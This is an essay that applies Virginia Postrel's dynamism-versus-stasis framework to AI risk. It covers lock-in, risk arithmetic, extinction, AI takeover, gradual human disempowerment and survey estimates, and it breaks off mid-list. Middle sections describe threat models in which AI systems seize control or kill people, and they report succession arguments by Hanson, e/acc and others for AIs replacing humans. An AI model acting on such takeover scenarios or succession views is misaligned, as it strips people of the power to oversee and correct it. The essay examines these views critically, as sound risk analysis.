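# AI catastrophe and lock-in as the end of an open-ended future

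## What do dynamism, stasis and an open-ended future mean?

Dynamism is the American writer Virginia Postrel's term for a process of social improvement in which many people try things, most attempts go wrong somewhere, and whoever notices the fault tries again, with no one deciding the outcome in advance. She calls the opposite ideal stasis. Postrel, a former editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, set out the contrast in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), and critics of technology regulation still draw on it. For example, the economist Lynne Kiesling wrote in *Progress and Its Enemies* (2024) that she learned from the book that using regulation to slow or control technological change tends to stifle innovation.

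The idea can also support the opposite conclusion when it is applied to artificial intelligence. If advanced AI could kill everyone, give one regime permanent power, or fix a single set of values for good, people who want the future left open would have a reason to want those risks reduced. Any of these outcomes would end trial and error, arguably more completely than a regulation could. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former board member of OpenAI, recast the AI safety debate in Postrel's terms in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). How widely such an argument applies depends on what "open" means and how trial and error works.

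### Two ideals

Postrel defines dynamism as "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition" and stasis as "a regulated, engineered world". Dynamists value evolution and learning, while stasists value stability and control.

As Kiesling points out, a stasist can want economic growth, so long as it follows a known and predictable course. Postrel sorts stasists into reactionaries, who want to return to an earlier way of life, and technocrats, who want progress to follow a plan. She told Geoff Kabaservice, in *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel* (2025), that technocrats are much the larger group and that technocracy has been the dominant form of government in liberal democracies for over a century.

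Postrel first sketched the scheme in a 1990 Washington Post article, which did not include technocrats. Adding them in the book changed how some people are classified. The present "abundance" movement, which wants more housing and energy, would have counted as dynamist under the 1990 version. Under the book's version, she places Ezra Klein, co-author of the movement's best-known manifesto, nearer the technocrats (he told her that he is one). Her test is who gets to decide what the change will be, rather than how much change people want.

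Trade is one of Postrel's examples. In the 1990s Pat Buchanan, a right-wing nationalist, and Ralph Nader, a left-wing consumer advocate, both opposed opening up international trade. In Toner's summary, the right worried about sovereignty and the left about social justice. Dynamists favoured free trade. It lets furniture makers in two countries try out designs and prices, and buyers choose among them, without either government having to know beforehand which will sell. A tariff that protects one country's makers settles part of the result in advance. The journalist William Greider complained that no one was at the wheel of global capitalism, and Postrel quoted a reviewer who asked in reply whom we would want there.

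That reply does not fully answer the opponents, because foreign competition closes factories, and the people who worked in them lose their jobs in an experiment they did not choose. But a country that regrets opening its markets still has a government, an economy and voters, so it can change the tariff.

### Trial and error as a procedure

Trial and error can sound like the absence of a method, but it works only under certain conditions:

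- People make varied attempts. Ten firms that copy one design learn little more than one firm would.
- Results come back to somebody, as a price, a complaint or a measurement.
- Those who get the news are free to act on it.
- Enough people, knowledge and working institutions survive a failure for someone to do the next attempt differently.

Postrel does not set out this breakdown herself, but much of it matches what she says about her influences. She follows the economist Paul Romer on variety. He argued that people can recombine existing resources and ideas in so many ways that the supply of new things is practically endless. Her view of feedback follows the engineer Henry Petroski, whose phrase "form follows failure" means that as soon as we have a thing, we see what is wrong with it and want to correct it.

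Email spam is a small case in which all the conditions held. In *AI Slop and Human Play*, Postrel recalls that spam threatened to make email nearly useless around the turn of the century, until statistical filters appeared. Users at first had to install the filters themselves, but email systems now include them. Anyone could write a filter, and users could see at once whether junk was still getting through and switch to something better. Email survived in the meantime.

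Mid-century urban renewal in the United States went differently, as Postrel told Brink Lindsey in *Rethinking our vision for the future, with Virginia Postrel* (2024). Governments seized whole neighbourhoods, bulldozed them and put up housing towers and empty civic plazas. The plans looked good in the architects' drawings, which showed them from above, but the results looked bad from the street. By the time anyone could compare the two, the people who knew the street had lost their homes. Correction still came, though clumsily. Postrel says opponents stopped the demolitions but also added so many hearings, vetoes and impact statements that building anything became hard.

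Her site lists the fields from which the book takes its examples, among them fashion, film, medicine, contact lenses, computers and fisheries. In most of these, a failure leaves plenty of people to learn from it, so the condition about survival is met automatically. Fisheries fit less well, because an overfished stock may not recover.

The argument for letting many people try things, instead of relying on one well-informed planner, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Postrel told Kabaservice that Hayek was a huge influence on her, particularly his idea of dispersed knowledge. As Kiesling explains it, a society's knowledge is scattered among individuals, and no single authority can collect and process it all. *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek's 1945 essay, uses tin as an example. If a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and users all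 over the world economise, though hardly any of them know why. The argument supports leaving choices to people close to the facts, but it does not establish any limit on how bad the worst choice can be.

The philosopher Karl Popper cared more about the size of mistakes. Postrel's title, *The Future and Its Enemies*, seems to echo that of Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), as an online commentary on her book notes. In his book, Popper contrasted piecemeal reform with utopian planning. A piecemeal reformer tries to fix a specific evil by changing one institution, then compares the result with what she expected. A planner who rebuilds a whole society changes so much at once that nobody can trace a bad result to its cause, and he is strongly tempted to silence the complaints he most needs to hear.

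Popper's reformer may well be a government official, so his scheme probably gives the state a larger role than many of Postrel's readers would like. But he wants reform to go piece by piece so that errors stay small enough to correct, and a dynamist can share that reason. He also observed that scientists can let their theories die in their place, which works only when what they test can fail without killing the experimenter.

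### Rules that leave room

None of this requires an absence of rules. Postrel told Kabaservice that she is no anarchist and that even at her most libertarian she never aimed to destroy the state. The book has a chapter on what she calls dynamist rules, and Toner reproduces its list of five marks. In plain words, such rules:

1. let people, alone or in groups, act on what they themselves know;
2. apply to simple, general units, which people may combine in many ways;
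3. let people make promises that others can believe, understand, rely on for a long time and enforce;
4. protect criticism, competition and feedback;
5. set up an outer framework within which people can create narrower rules of their own, and let those compete.

Contract law is an obvious example. It mostly leaves the terms to the two parties and governs what happens once they have agreed. Stasist rules, by contrast, are meant to govern each new situation in detail. Postrel mentions broadcasting regulations and laws against working at home, both written as if technology and tastes will stay as they are. In the interview with Kabaservice she raised a carbon tax as one way for a government to act on the climate when it has to act, because a tax introduces a price that carries information to everyone who burns fuel. The tax leaves each firm and household to find its own way of emitting less,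 although it is still a regulation in the everyday sense and a heavy one could hurt.

Postrel's dynamism includes lasting commitments, so it does not simply mean keeping every option open. Promises close options on purpose. A family that signs a thirty-year mortgage, for example, gives up some freedom to move in exchange for a house. Postrel wants such promises because, as she told Kabaservice, people want a future that preserves what they like about the past. Her example is the traditional dress of Maya women in Guatemala, which now mixes styles from different villages and includes some machine-made pieces but is still recognisably Maya. Dynamism is therefore compatible with people binding themselves, and the difficulty begins when a few people bind everyone, or bind people who are not yet born.

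In a passage published in Reason, Postrel herself cautions that although the same broad patterns appear in areas as different as financial markets, architecture and international science, we can fully apply them to a specific case only when we understand that system. People have centuries of experience with trade but none with AI more capable than any yet built.

### Three meanings of "open-ended"

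Postrel uses the word "open-ended" throughout her writing. In a C-SPAN interview with Brian Lamb, she contrasted an open-ended vision of the future with the notion that someone should control the future, manage it or keep it stable in a past form. The term covers at least three different ideas, which are easy to confuse because they usually appear together.

"Open-ended" can mean that many outcomes are still possible, regardless of who, if anyone, chooses among them. In this sense, the future is open-ended even for passengers on a ship that has lost its rudder, since they could wash up on any of fifty coasts even though they can't choose which.

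"Open-ended" can also mean that new things keep appearing. Biological evolution was open-ended in this sense. For hundreds of millions of years before people existed, it kept producing new kinds of creatures without anyone directing it.

An open-ended future can also mean that people have the power to change course if they come to dislike where they are heading. They can have this power even where almost nothing new happens. For example, a village that votes every spring on whether to keep its old customs, and keeps them every time, has an open future in this sense, unlike the drifting ship.

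Postrel's dynamism clearly includes novelty, and her insistence that no outcome is fixed implies a wide range of possibilities. She is less explicit about the power to change course. Toner, who counts human agency as a core part of dynamism, concedes that Postrel does not write about it directly. Still, human trial and error requires that power, because feedback is useless to people who cannot act on it. An open-ended future in the full sense is therefore one in which many outcomes remain possible and people can still try things, fail and change course. Such a future should produce novelty, but novelty alone is poor evidence that people are still in charge.

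### AGI, existential catastrophe and lock-in

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Cost matters because a machine that matched a surgeon or a soldier at a thousand times the price would not replace most surgeons or soldiers.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Permanence sets it apart from ordinary disasters, however large. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, but Europe recovered.

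Lock-in is an event after which some important, previously uncertain feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to turn out any other way, though writers on the subject differ on exactly what counts. Lock-in can be good. If humanity made sure that slavery could never return, that would be a lock-in, and few people would regret losing the option. Extinction also fits the definition, since it permanently settles whether there will be any people.

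### Postrel on AI

Postrel's remarks about AI mostly concern work and culture. In the 2024 interview with Lindsey, she said she expected AI to make many white-collar jobs obsolete, such as writing press releases. The first episode of her podcast, *Dean Ball on AI regulation*, was a conversation with Ball, who was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University. In her essay on "AI slop", the poor and overabundant output of AI tools, she is optimistic about what the tools can do for human creativity and predicts that AI agents will filter out the slop much as filters dealt with spam. In February 2026, her newsletter, *Virginia's Newsletter*, ran a piece on scammers who use AI to write to authors.

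In *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel* (2026), another conversation with Lindsey, she expected a slow and complicated shift from some kinds of office work to work that needs a person's physical presence, with winners and losers at various levels of society. She attributed public fear of AI largely to ordinary worry about unemployment, and thought that journalists, whose own trade has been in a depression for at least 25 years, colour the news about AI.

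Neither the essay on slop nor the 2026 interview discusses extinction, AI takeover (AI systems holding decisive power over the world) or permanent tyranny. *Why the Anti-Promethean Backlash?* (2025) describes a backlash against things like power plants and new housing, so it is weak evidence of what Postrel would say about a technology whose failure might leave no one to try again. A sceptic of AI risk might still cite it because it names "safetyism", a heightened concern for physical security, as a major driver of the turn against progress after about 1970.

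## How does the argument for risk reduction run?

The argument takes a dynamist's own reason for wanting an open future and turns it into a reason for caution about AI. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An open-ended future is valuable largely because it lets people find their mistakes and correct them.
2. Some outcomes would end correction for good.
3. Advanced AI makes such outcomes more likely.
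4. Regulation usually leaves correction possible.
5. So a friend of openness has reason to accept some restraint on AI that lowers the risk.

The premise about why openness matters is a claim about value, and evidence alone cannot settle it. Someone who loves novelty for its own sake might reject it and be content with a world of inventive machines and no people. The other three premises are factual, so a person could share the value and still reject the conclusion because she thinks AI takeover is impossible or that governments never give up a power once they have it.

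The argument also makes a factual assumption, that the restraint lowers the risk rather than just moving the work to a less careful country. It makes a value assumption too, that losing all future correction is worse than losing some of it for a while. Few dynamists would deny that, but how much worse it is matters if the restraint has any downsides.

The argument gives a reason for some restraint, but it doesn't show that risk reduction is the only thing that matters. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against that stronger view, on the grounds that people can influence the long-term future in many other ways. A dynamist can agree with the paper and still accept the argument here.

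### Errors that leave no one to learn

The claim that some outcomes leave no chance of correction goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Bostrom thought a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but "endurable" for humanity, and so not existential, because humanity could eventually recover. People usually manage danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom thought this approach unworkable for existential risks because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". He called instead for foresight and a willingness to take preventive action and bear its costs.

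His example of the earliest man-made existential risk is the first atomic explosion. Some people worried at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but nobody could safely have found that out by trying, so they had to do the calculation first.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, described a further difficulty in an interview with Andy Fitch. To measure a 1% chance by experiment, you might need a thousand trials. For an existential catastrophe there are no past trials, so people have to estimate the probability from indirect evidence and reasoning. Ord admitted that this is less certain than ordinary science, and that institutions convinced they must never fail might overreach.

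Bostrom's claim is close to true by definition when the error is the final one, but people may still be able to learn something beforehand. If an AI system misreads an instruction and deletes a company's database, people can still study what went wrong. Trial and error fails only if the first serious failure could be the last, or if we can learn little about large failures from small ones. Whether advanced AI meets either condition is a factual question that needs its own evidence.

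Dynamists can guard against many dangers by keeping a lot of independent attempts going, so that no single failure ruins everything. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, calculated how well this can work. Suppose you keep some data on a hard drive that has an even chance of failing each year. Every year you add another drive and restore any that failed from the ones that still work. The data then have about a 29% chance of lasting forever, which is surprisingly high for such unreliable drives.

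But the result depends on the drives failing independently. If there is any constant yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys them all at once, the chance of lasting for ever drops to zero. A thousand competing AI firms resemble a thousand drives only as long as one firm's failure does not affect the others. If one firm's system could take control of the world, each additional firm would add another chance of that happening.

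Some people doubt that any human error could be so final. According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, we are not powerful enough to make a weapon that annihilates humanity, and not so weak that we couldn't recover from the errors of normal science and technology. The record so far fits this view, but it is weak evidence because only members of a species that has survived can examine it. The essay's reasoning also concerns annihilation and recovery by people who are still free to act, so it has little bearing on a world in which people survive but no longer have any power.

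### Toner's version

Toner applied Postrel's scheme to AI because she thought critics of AI safety were aiming at the wrong target. They often portray its advocates as hostile to technology or afraid of risk. In her experience many are early adopters who like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. What provokes the critics, she thinks, is a streak of stasis in some of the proposed remedies. She gives several examples:

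- the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be better, and ideally only one;
- efforts to keep dangerous technology in few hands;
- a short-lived push in 2023 to license the training of the most advanced models;
- the habit of asking people for their "theory of victory", as if there were one finished state to aim for.

Her sharpest criticism is of a later paper by Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. It describes hypothetical technologies that would destroy civilisation by default, and concludes that a general ability to cope with them would require real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere. Bostrom explained why trial and error can fail, but such surveillance is the remedy a dynamist would like least.

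Toner thinks the danger remains even if the remedies are bad. She names three threats to a dynamic future: people could use AI to take power and keep it, AI systems could themselves take over, and people could gradually give up their ability to steer. Because her version of dynamism requires human agency, a thriving economy of AI inventors would not qualify if humans were dead or powerless. For her, preventing the worst cases is therefore only a first step, and preventing them by massively concentrating power would not count as success.

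This makes her position more demanding than the numbered argument. She wants to reduce the danger in a way that leaves room for decentralised experiment afterwards. She suggests some policies that might do both, but says plainly that she has no solution.

Her essay names the threats but doesn't try to show that they are likely, so someone who doubts that advanced AI makes final outcomes more likely will need other evidence. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) supplies part of it, arguing that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. That would require people to learn how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they choose. If they never learn this but keep building more capable systems, the paper predicts a world run by AI with the wrong goals, not a return to business as usual. Its claims are about what is feasible,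 and it only briefly discusses whether anyone would want to build such institutions.

Forecasts address likelihood more directly, but they disagree. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and subject experts put it at about 6%. Ord's estimate for all existential catastrophes, including those that leave survivors, is one in six. None of these figures separates out the risk from AI, and nobody has a track record at predicting extinction. Still, even a 1% chance is high for something that cannot be undone.

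### Fast change and stable rules

David Manheim replied to Toner in 2025 that rapid change can damage an open society well before anything final happens. He agreed that she had identified a key dimension of the dispute. His argument starts from the premise that people who deal with each other repeatedly under steady rules can usually work out how to cooperate. If the rules keep shifting, they can't tell whether they are still playing the same game.

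The lasting promises and competing sets of rules that Postrel favours take time to develop. An insurer can price the risk of a house fire, for example, because houses burn in much the same way from one decade to the next. If the main hazards changed every few months, the insurer would have nothing to base a price on and would probably stop selling the policy. Manheim also drew a comparison with evolution, which works even though most mutations do harm. The best rate of mutation falls as organisms become more complex.

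He still favoured building more housing, energy and transport, which change life in ways that we broadly understand. He thought smarter-than-human AI was different, and he wanted society to make an active choice about whether to build it at all.

Manheim's point gives a dynamist a reason for restraint that does not depend on extinction or permanent tyranny. But he offers no measure of how fast is too fast, and he says the international order adapted to shipping containers, computers and the internet and mostly stayed stable. A society that changes too quickly for its institutions can slow down later, at least if people are still in charge. The case for treating some AI risks differently therefore still depends largely on those risks being irreversible.

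### What finality does to the odds

An absorbing state is a condition that a process can enter but never leave. In a very simple model, the world is either open or closed, and closed is an absorbing state. Each year, an open world has a chance *r* of closing. To still be open after *n* years, it must avoid closing in every one of them, so the chance is (1 − *r*)^*n*.

Suppose that *r* is 0.1%, a danger that most people would never notice in their lifetimes. The chance that the future is still open is then (1 − 0.001)^*n*, which is about 90% after a century, 37% after 1,000 years and 0.7% after 5,000 years, a period no longer than recorded history.

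The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, but it falls within the range of the estimates. Spread evenly over roughly eighty years, the experts' 6% comes to about 0.08% a year, Ord's one in six to about 0.23%, and the superforecasters' 1% to only about 0.013%.

The long-run odds are very different for a condition that people can leave. A country might have a 1% chance each year of adopting some bad regulation, ten times the risk in the previous example, and a 5% chance each year of repealing it once adopted. In the long run, it would spend about five-sixths of its time without the regulation. The argument therefore depends heavily on regulation being reversible. If the chance of repeal fell to zero, the regulation would become an absorbing state too.

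The model of an open and a closed world assumes several things:

- The yearly risk is the same every year, whatever has happened before.
- We know what that risk is.
- The world is fully open or fully closed, with nothing in between.
- No one ever escapes from a closed world.
- Extinction, AI takeover and permanent tyranny all count as the same loss.

Each of these is doubtful. The essay *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* used a similar model, and one reader objected that even a risk of 0.01% per century would make surviving ten billion years practically impossible if it stayed constant and independent across centuries. The reader found this absurd because engineers routinely make complicated things far safer.

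Uncertainty about the risk also matters a lot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the yearly risk is 0.2% and a 50% chance that it is zero. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance that the future is still open after 5,000 years is about 50%, rather than the 0.7% that a constant 0.1% risk would give. The simple formula shows the effect of a constant, known risk, and is a poor forecast of how long an open future will last.

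### Existential security

An open future can last indefinitely only if the yearly risk keeps falling. Ord uses the term "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security* quotes his example from *The Precipice* (2020). If humanity got the risk down to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average. If it instead kept cutting the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, it would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

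The same pattern appears with yearly figures:

| Yearly risk | Still open after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 5,000 years | After 50,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.01%, constant | 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% at first, falling by a hundredth of itself each year | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Cutting a constant risk to a tenth makes the open future last about ten times as long, but it still ends. The falling risk starts ten times higher than this reduced risk but does better over the long run. To leave a lasting chance of escape, though, a risk must fall fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite total, as Eubanks showed. If the risk is 10% in the first century, half that in the second, a third of the original 10% in the third, and so on, it falls for ever, but the total has no limit and the chance of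 escape still shrinks towards zero, though very slowly.

In practice, there is one exception. *What is existential security* points out that a tiny constant risk would be acceptable if the universe limits how long the future can last. At a risk of one in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be only about 1%.

Ord gives several reasons why the risk could fall. Better institutions and a better understanding of the dangers would keep helping for many centuries. New dangers might also stop appearing, for example because technology reaches a ceiling. That last possibility ought to bother a dynamist, since Postrel envisions a future in which people keep inventing things.

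Risk could also rise. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a world in which each person or group with access to a civilisation-ending technology has a small chance of using it. In one case, the world has an even chance of lasting 600 years if the number with access stays constant, and of lasting only about 190 years if that number grows by 1% a year. Dynamists usually want technologies to spread widely, but here that would shorten an open society's life unless its defences also improved.

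David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows that the case for reducing risk depends heavily on whether the risk will later fall. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. An action that cuts this century's risk by some fraction, and leaves later risks alone, is then worth exactly that fraction of one century's value. This holds whether the risk is 20% or 2% per century, because a more dangerous world also has less expected future to save. So a restraint that cuts this century's risk by a tenth would be worth accepting if it sacrificed less than a tenth of the century's value.

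A dynamist could accept light restraint on those terms without any opinion about the distant future. Heavier restraint is harder to justify unless it also lowers later risks, or unless this century is unusually dangerous and later ones will be much safer. Thorstad uses the name "time of perils" hypothesis for the idea that risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he examined three arguments for the hypothesis and found none convincing.

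## Would extinction or AI takeover end the open future?

Human extinction seems the clearest way to end an open future, because nobody would be left to carry on trial and error unless other intelligent life replaced us. The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that our part of the universe would stay empty for good. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he roughly estimates that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would evolve high intelligence and rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If that never happened, or if all life on Earth died, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our region at around 50%.

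Suppose both chances are exactly 50%. Our region then stays empty only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Cutting human extinction risk by one percentage point would therefore raise the chance of any civilisation existing here by only a quarter of a point. MacAskill concludes that if the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first seems.

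Both estimates are guesses. Crows, octopuses and elephants suggest that considerable intelligence can evolve more than once. But in over 500 million years of animal life, only one species has built a civilisation, and nobody has found any sign of aliens.

### Whose open future?

Even if MacAskill is right, our open future would still be over, though the new species would have its own. The argument for reducing risk starts from the value of people finding and correcting their mistakes. If a laboratory accident killed everyone, and the descendants of raccoons built laboratories fifty million years later, they would probably know nothing about our accident and could easily repeat it.

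How much a dynamist would lose through extinction therefore depends on what she cares about. If she values openness wherever it occurs, and replacements are likely, she would lose only part of what she values, but she would lose all of it if she values openness for the people alive now and their descendants. Postrel's wish for a future that preserves what people like about the past fits the second view better, since traditions such as Maya dress would not survive. Eight billion deaths would also be terrible regardless of what happened to openness.

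The chance of another species evolving is also less relevant to an AI takeover than to an asteroid impact. An AI system that killed people to take control would presumably still exist afterwards, and would have little reason to let another species take over.

AI could contribute to extinction without taking over, though. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", simple instructions, cheap to follow, that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably find one eventually and that superintelligent AI would speed up the discovery. A perfectly obedient system could help a doomsday cult find one. He thinks the amount of power a system confers matters more than whether a person or the system itself is in charge.

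Sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed account of how AI could kill everyone. Nielsen replies that any route people can already describe in detail didn't take superhuman intelligence to find. This is a fair explanation of why the evidence is thin, but it also makes the claim hard to test.

### Invention without people

It is harder to say whether an AI takeover would end the open future than whether an empty planet would. MacAskill expects that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation. That civilisation might produce more inventions than ever, so someone who values discovery and competition could ask why a dynamist would object.

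Toner's requirement of human agency rules out such a world. She thinks Postrel would not celebrate even a world where rich corporations invented and competed while most people could not take part. If dynamists drop the requirement, she says, they end up with the future effective accelerationists want, which she considers much easier to achieve and much less appealing. She uses Bostrom's phrase for such a world, "a Disneyland with no children".

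Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that advocates faster technological progress. Its founders gave a physical argument for this in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They hold that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive forms of this process. They also cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. They expect central control to lose out to free experiment in the long run because it suppresses variety.

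A dynamist could agree with much of this, especially the distrust of planners. But the accelerationists value adaptation and growth for their own sake and say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They understand open-endedness as novelty, which doesn't require any people. Biological fitness is only success at leaving copies, so a population can become fitter without anyone in it being better off. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because the patient's nutrients could be used elsewhere in the universe.

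Their argument doesn't support every kind of takeover, either. A single AI system that seized control and suppressed its rivals would leave less variety than there is now. An accelerationist who takes Fisher's theorem seriously should dislike that outcome too.

Some advocates of AI succession think only a worthy AI should replace us. Daniel Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, has a series called "Worthy Successor" about the kinds of posthuman intelligence that deserve to steer the future. On this view, the power to change course still matters, but the successor would hold it. Someone would have to judge which system is worthy before handing over control, and might not be able to reconsider afterward.

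The economist Robin Hanson makes the most developed argument of this kind in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He argues that natural selection favours wariness towards rivals who live alongside us and indulgence towards descendants, even very different ones. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes her behaviour and that of her descendants, and says that for at least ten thousand years these have been mostly cultural rather than biological. In his view, we are now passing our culture on to AIs, including humour, friendship, law and liberty. He concludes that AIs are literally our descendants and that fighting them because they are strange would be a mistake.

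Hanson compares this to banning people from leaving Earth because those who settled in space might one day outnumber the rest. He wants AIs to be free to adapt and to choose what they become. So unlike the accelerationists, he relies on the power to change course, but he extends that power to machines.

In a later post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson admits his definition is very broad. Under it, if you kick a pebble and it knocks another in the same direction, the second pebble's motion counts as a descendant. He says the descendants most worth indulging inherit many of our features, need our support, are likely to spread widely, and do the least harm to our other descendants. Those others include our children and grandchildren, so an AI that killed or subjugated them would do badly by Hanson's standard, however much of our culture it had inherited.

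Several readers objected that they love particular humans and humanity in general, and that calling machines "descendants" in a technical sense gives them no reason to care about them. The essay *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* makes a different objection to Hanson, who accuses people of fearing AIs out of prejudice. His accusation holds only if AIs are no more likely than future humans to murder everyone, overthrow governments or pursue worthless goals, which is a factual question that the definition of "descendant" cannot settle.

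Whether AIs could count among the "people" who keep a future open is partly a question about values, and Toner sets aside the case of post-humans. A dynamist can be undecided on this question and still want to prevent a takeover. If people chose to give AIs more power step by step, they could stop when something went wrong, but a takeover would remove that chance. For example, the AIs might turn out to have no experiences, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. The accelerationists dismiss this worry by arguing that evolution would favour conscious minds, but they give little evidence for this.

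### Losing control without a disaster

People could also lose power without any AI system rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. We steer them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also depend on us as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and we easily overlook how much this dependence protects us, because we have never lived without it.

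In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers earn it by working. If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Wages would shrink as a share of income, and businesses would increasingly produce what AI-run firms bought. Prices would still carry information, as Hayek described, but less and less of it would be about what people want.

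Governments would then draw most of their taxes from AI companies instead of workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that get their revenue from oil and can ignore their citizens. Even dictators have needed soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces might not refuse, and a government with good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it began.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems made and spread most ideas, an ideology that harms people could thrive without human followers.

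The obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. People can buy food again, but they depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs them for revenue. If citizens get more control over the state to compensate, whoever shapes their beliefs also gains power.

In the milder version of the outcome, people stay rich and comfortable but lose influence. Elections continue, though officials rely on AI systems to draft and explain laws. In the harsher version, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The milder version matters more for what "open-ended" means, because it would still have plenty of novelty, and perhaps many possible outcomes, but people could not change course.

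The argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, and nobody has observed the whole process. The comparisons are mixed. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil, though it was already a democracy when it discovered the oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people slowly lose power. If mass unemployment set off a depression or a revolt, AI progress might well stall, and voters might act while their votes still counted.

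Gradual disempowerment is therefore less certain to be final than extinction. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" because by the time people wanted to resist, they would have lost their money, their political leverage and perhaps their understanding of events. That is plausible for the late stages. In the early stages, the main danger is probably that nothing dramatic prompts people to act.

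### How likely are these outcomes?

Estimates of the risk come from asking people, so they depend heavily on who answers and on the exact question. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one version of the question, in which AI Impacts asked respondents to estimate the likelihood of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

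The group ran its latest survey round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian article on the results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question was 10%, double the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%.

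In its 2022 tournament, which produced the 1% and 6% figures for extinction from all causes, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about extinction caused by AI alone.

| Who answered | Date | Outcome | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
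| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | 10% (median) |

The rows are not directly comparable. A researcher who thought extinction impossible but gradual disempowerment quite likely could have given AI Impacts a high probability and the tournament zero. AI Impacts also set no deadline for the outcome, and its survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less.

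Individual estimates also vary widely around the medians. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that in the 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. In the tournament, the middle 90% of non-zero answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Self-selection can shift the figures even further. Before a public event at Harvard began, attendees who answered a similar question gave an average of 50.5%.

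Some widely reported figures concern much smaller disasters than extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report in which more than 270 experts gave AI a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic harm" within five years without further safeguards. The threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single large hurricane can cause losses that large. The experts probably took part in the study behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew about 45% of its panel from universities and only 4% from frontier AI companies.

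In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Humanity could recover from that, as Europe did from the Black Death, so even a reliable answer would not give the chance that an open future ends. A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr republished in Greek in September drew on the institute's surveys to reach its own rough verdict that AI probably won't kill us all, but that the odds are worryingly high.

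Individual researchers have given higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several:

- Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%.
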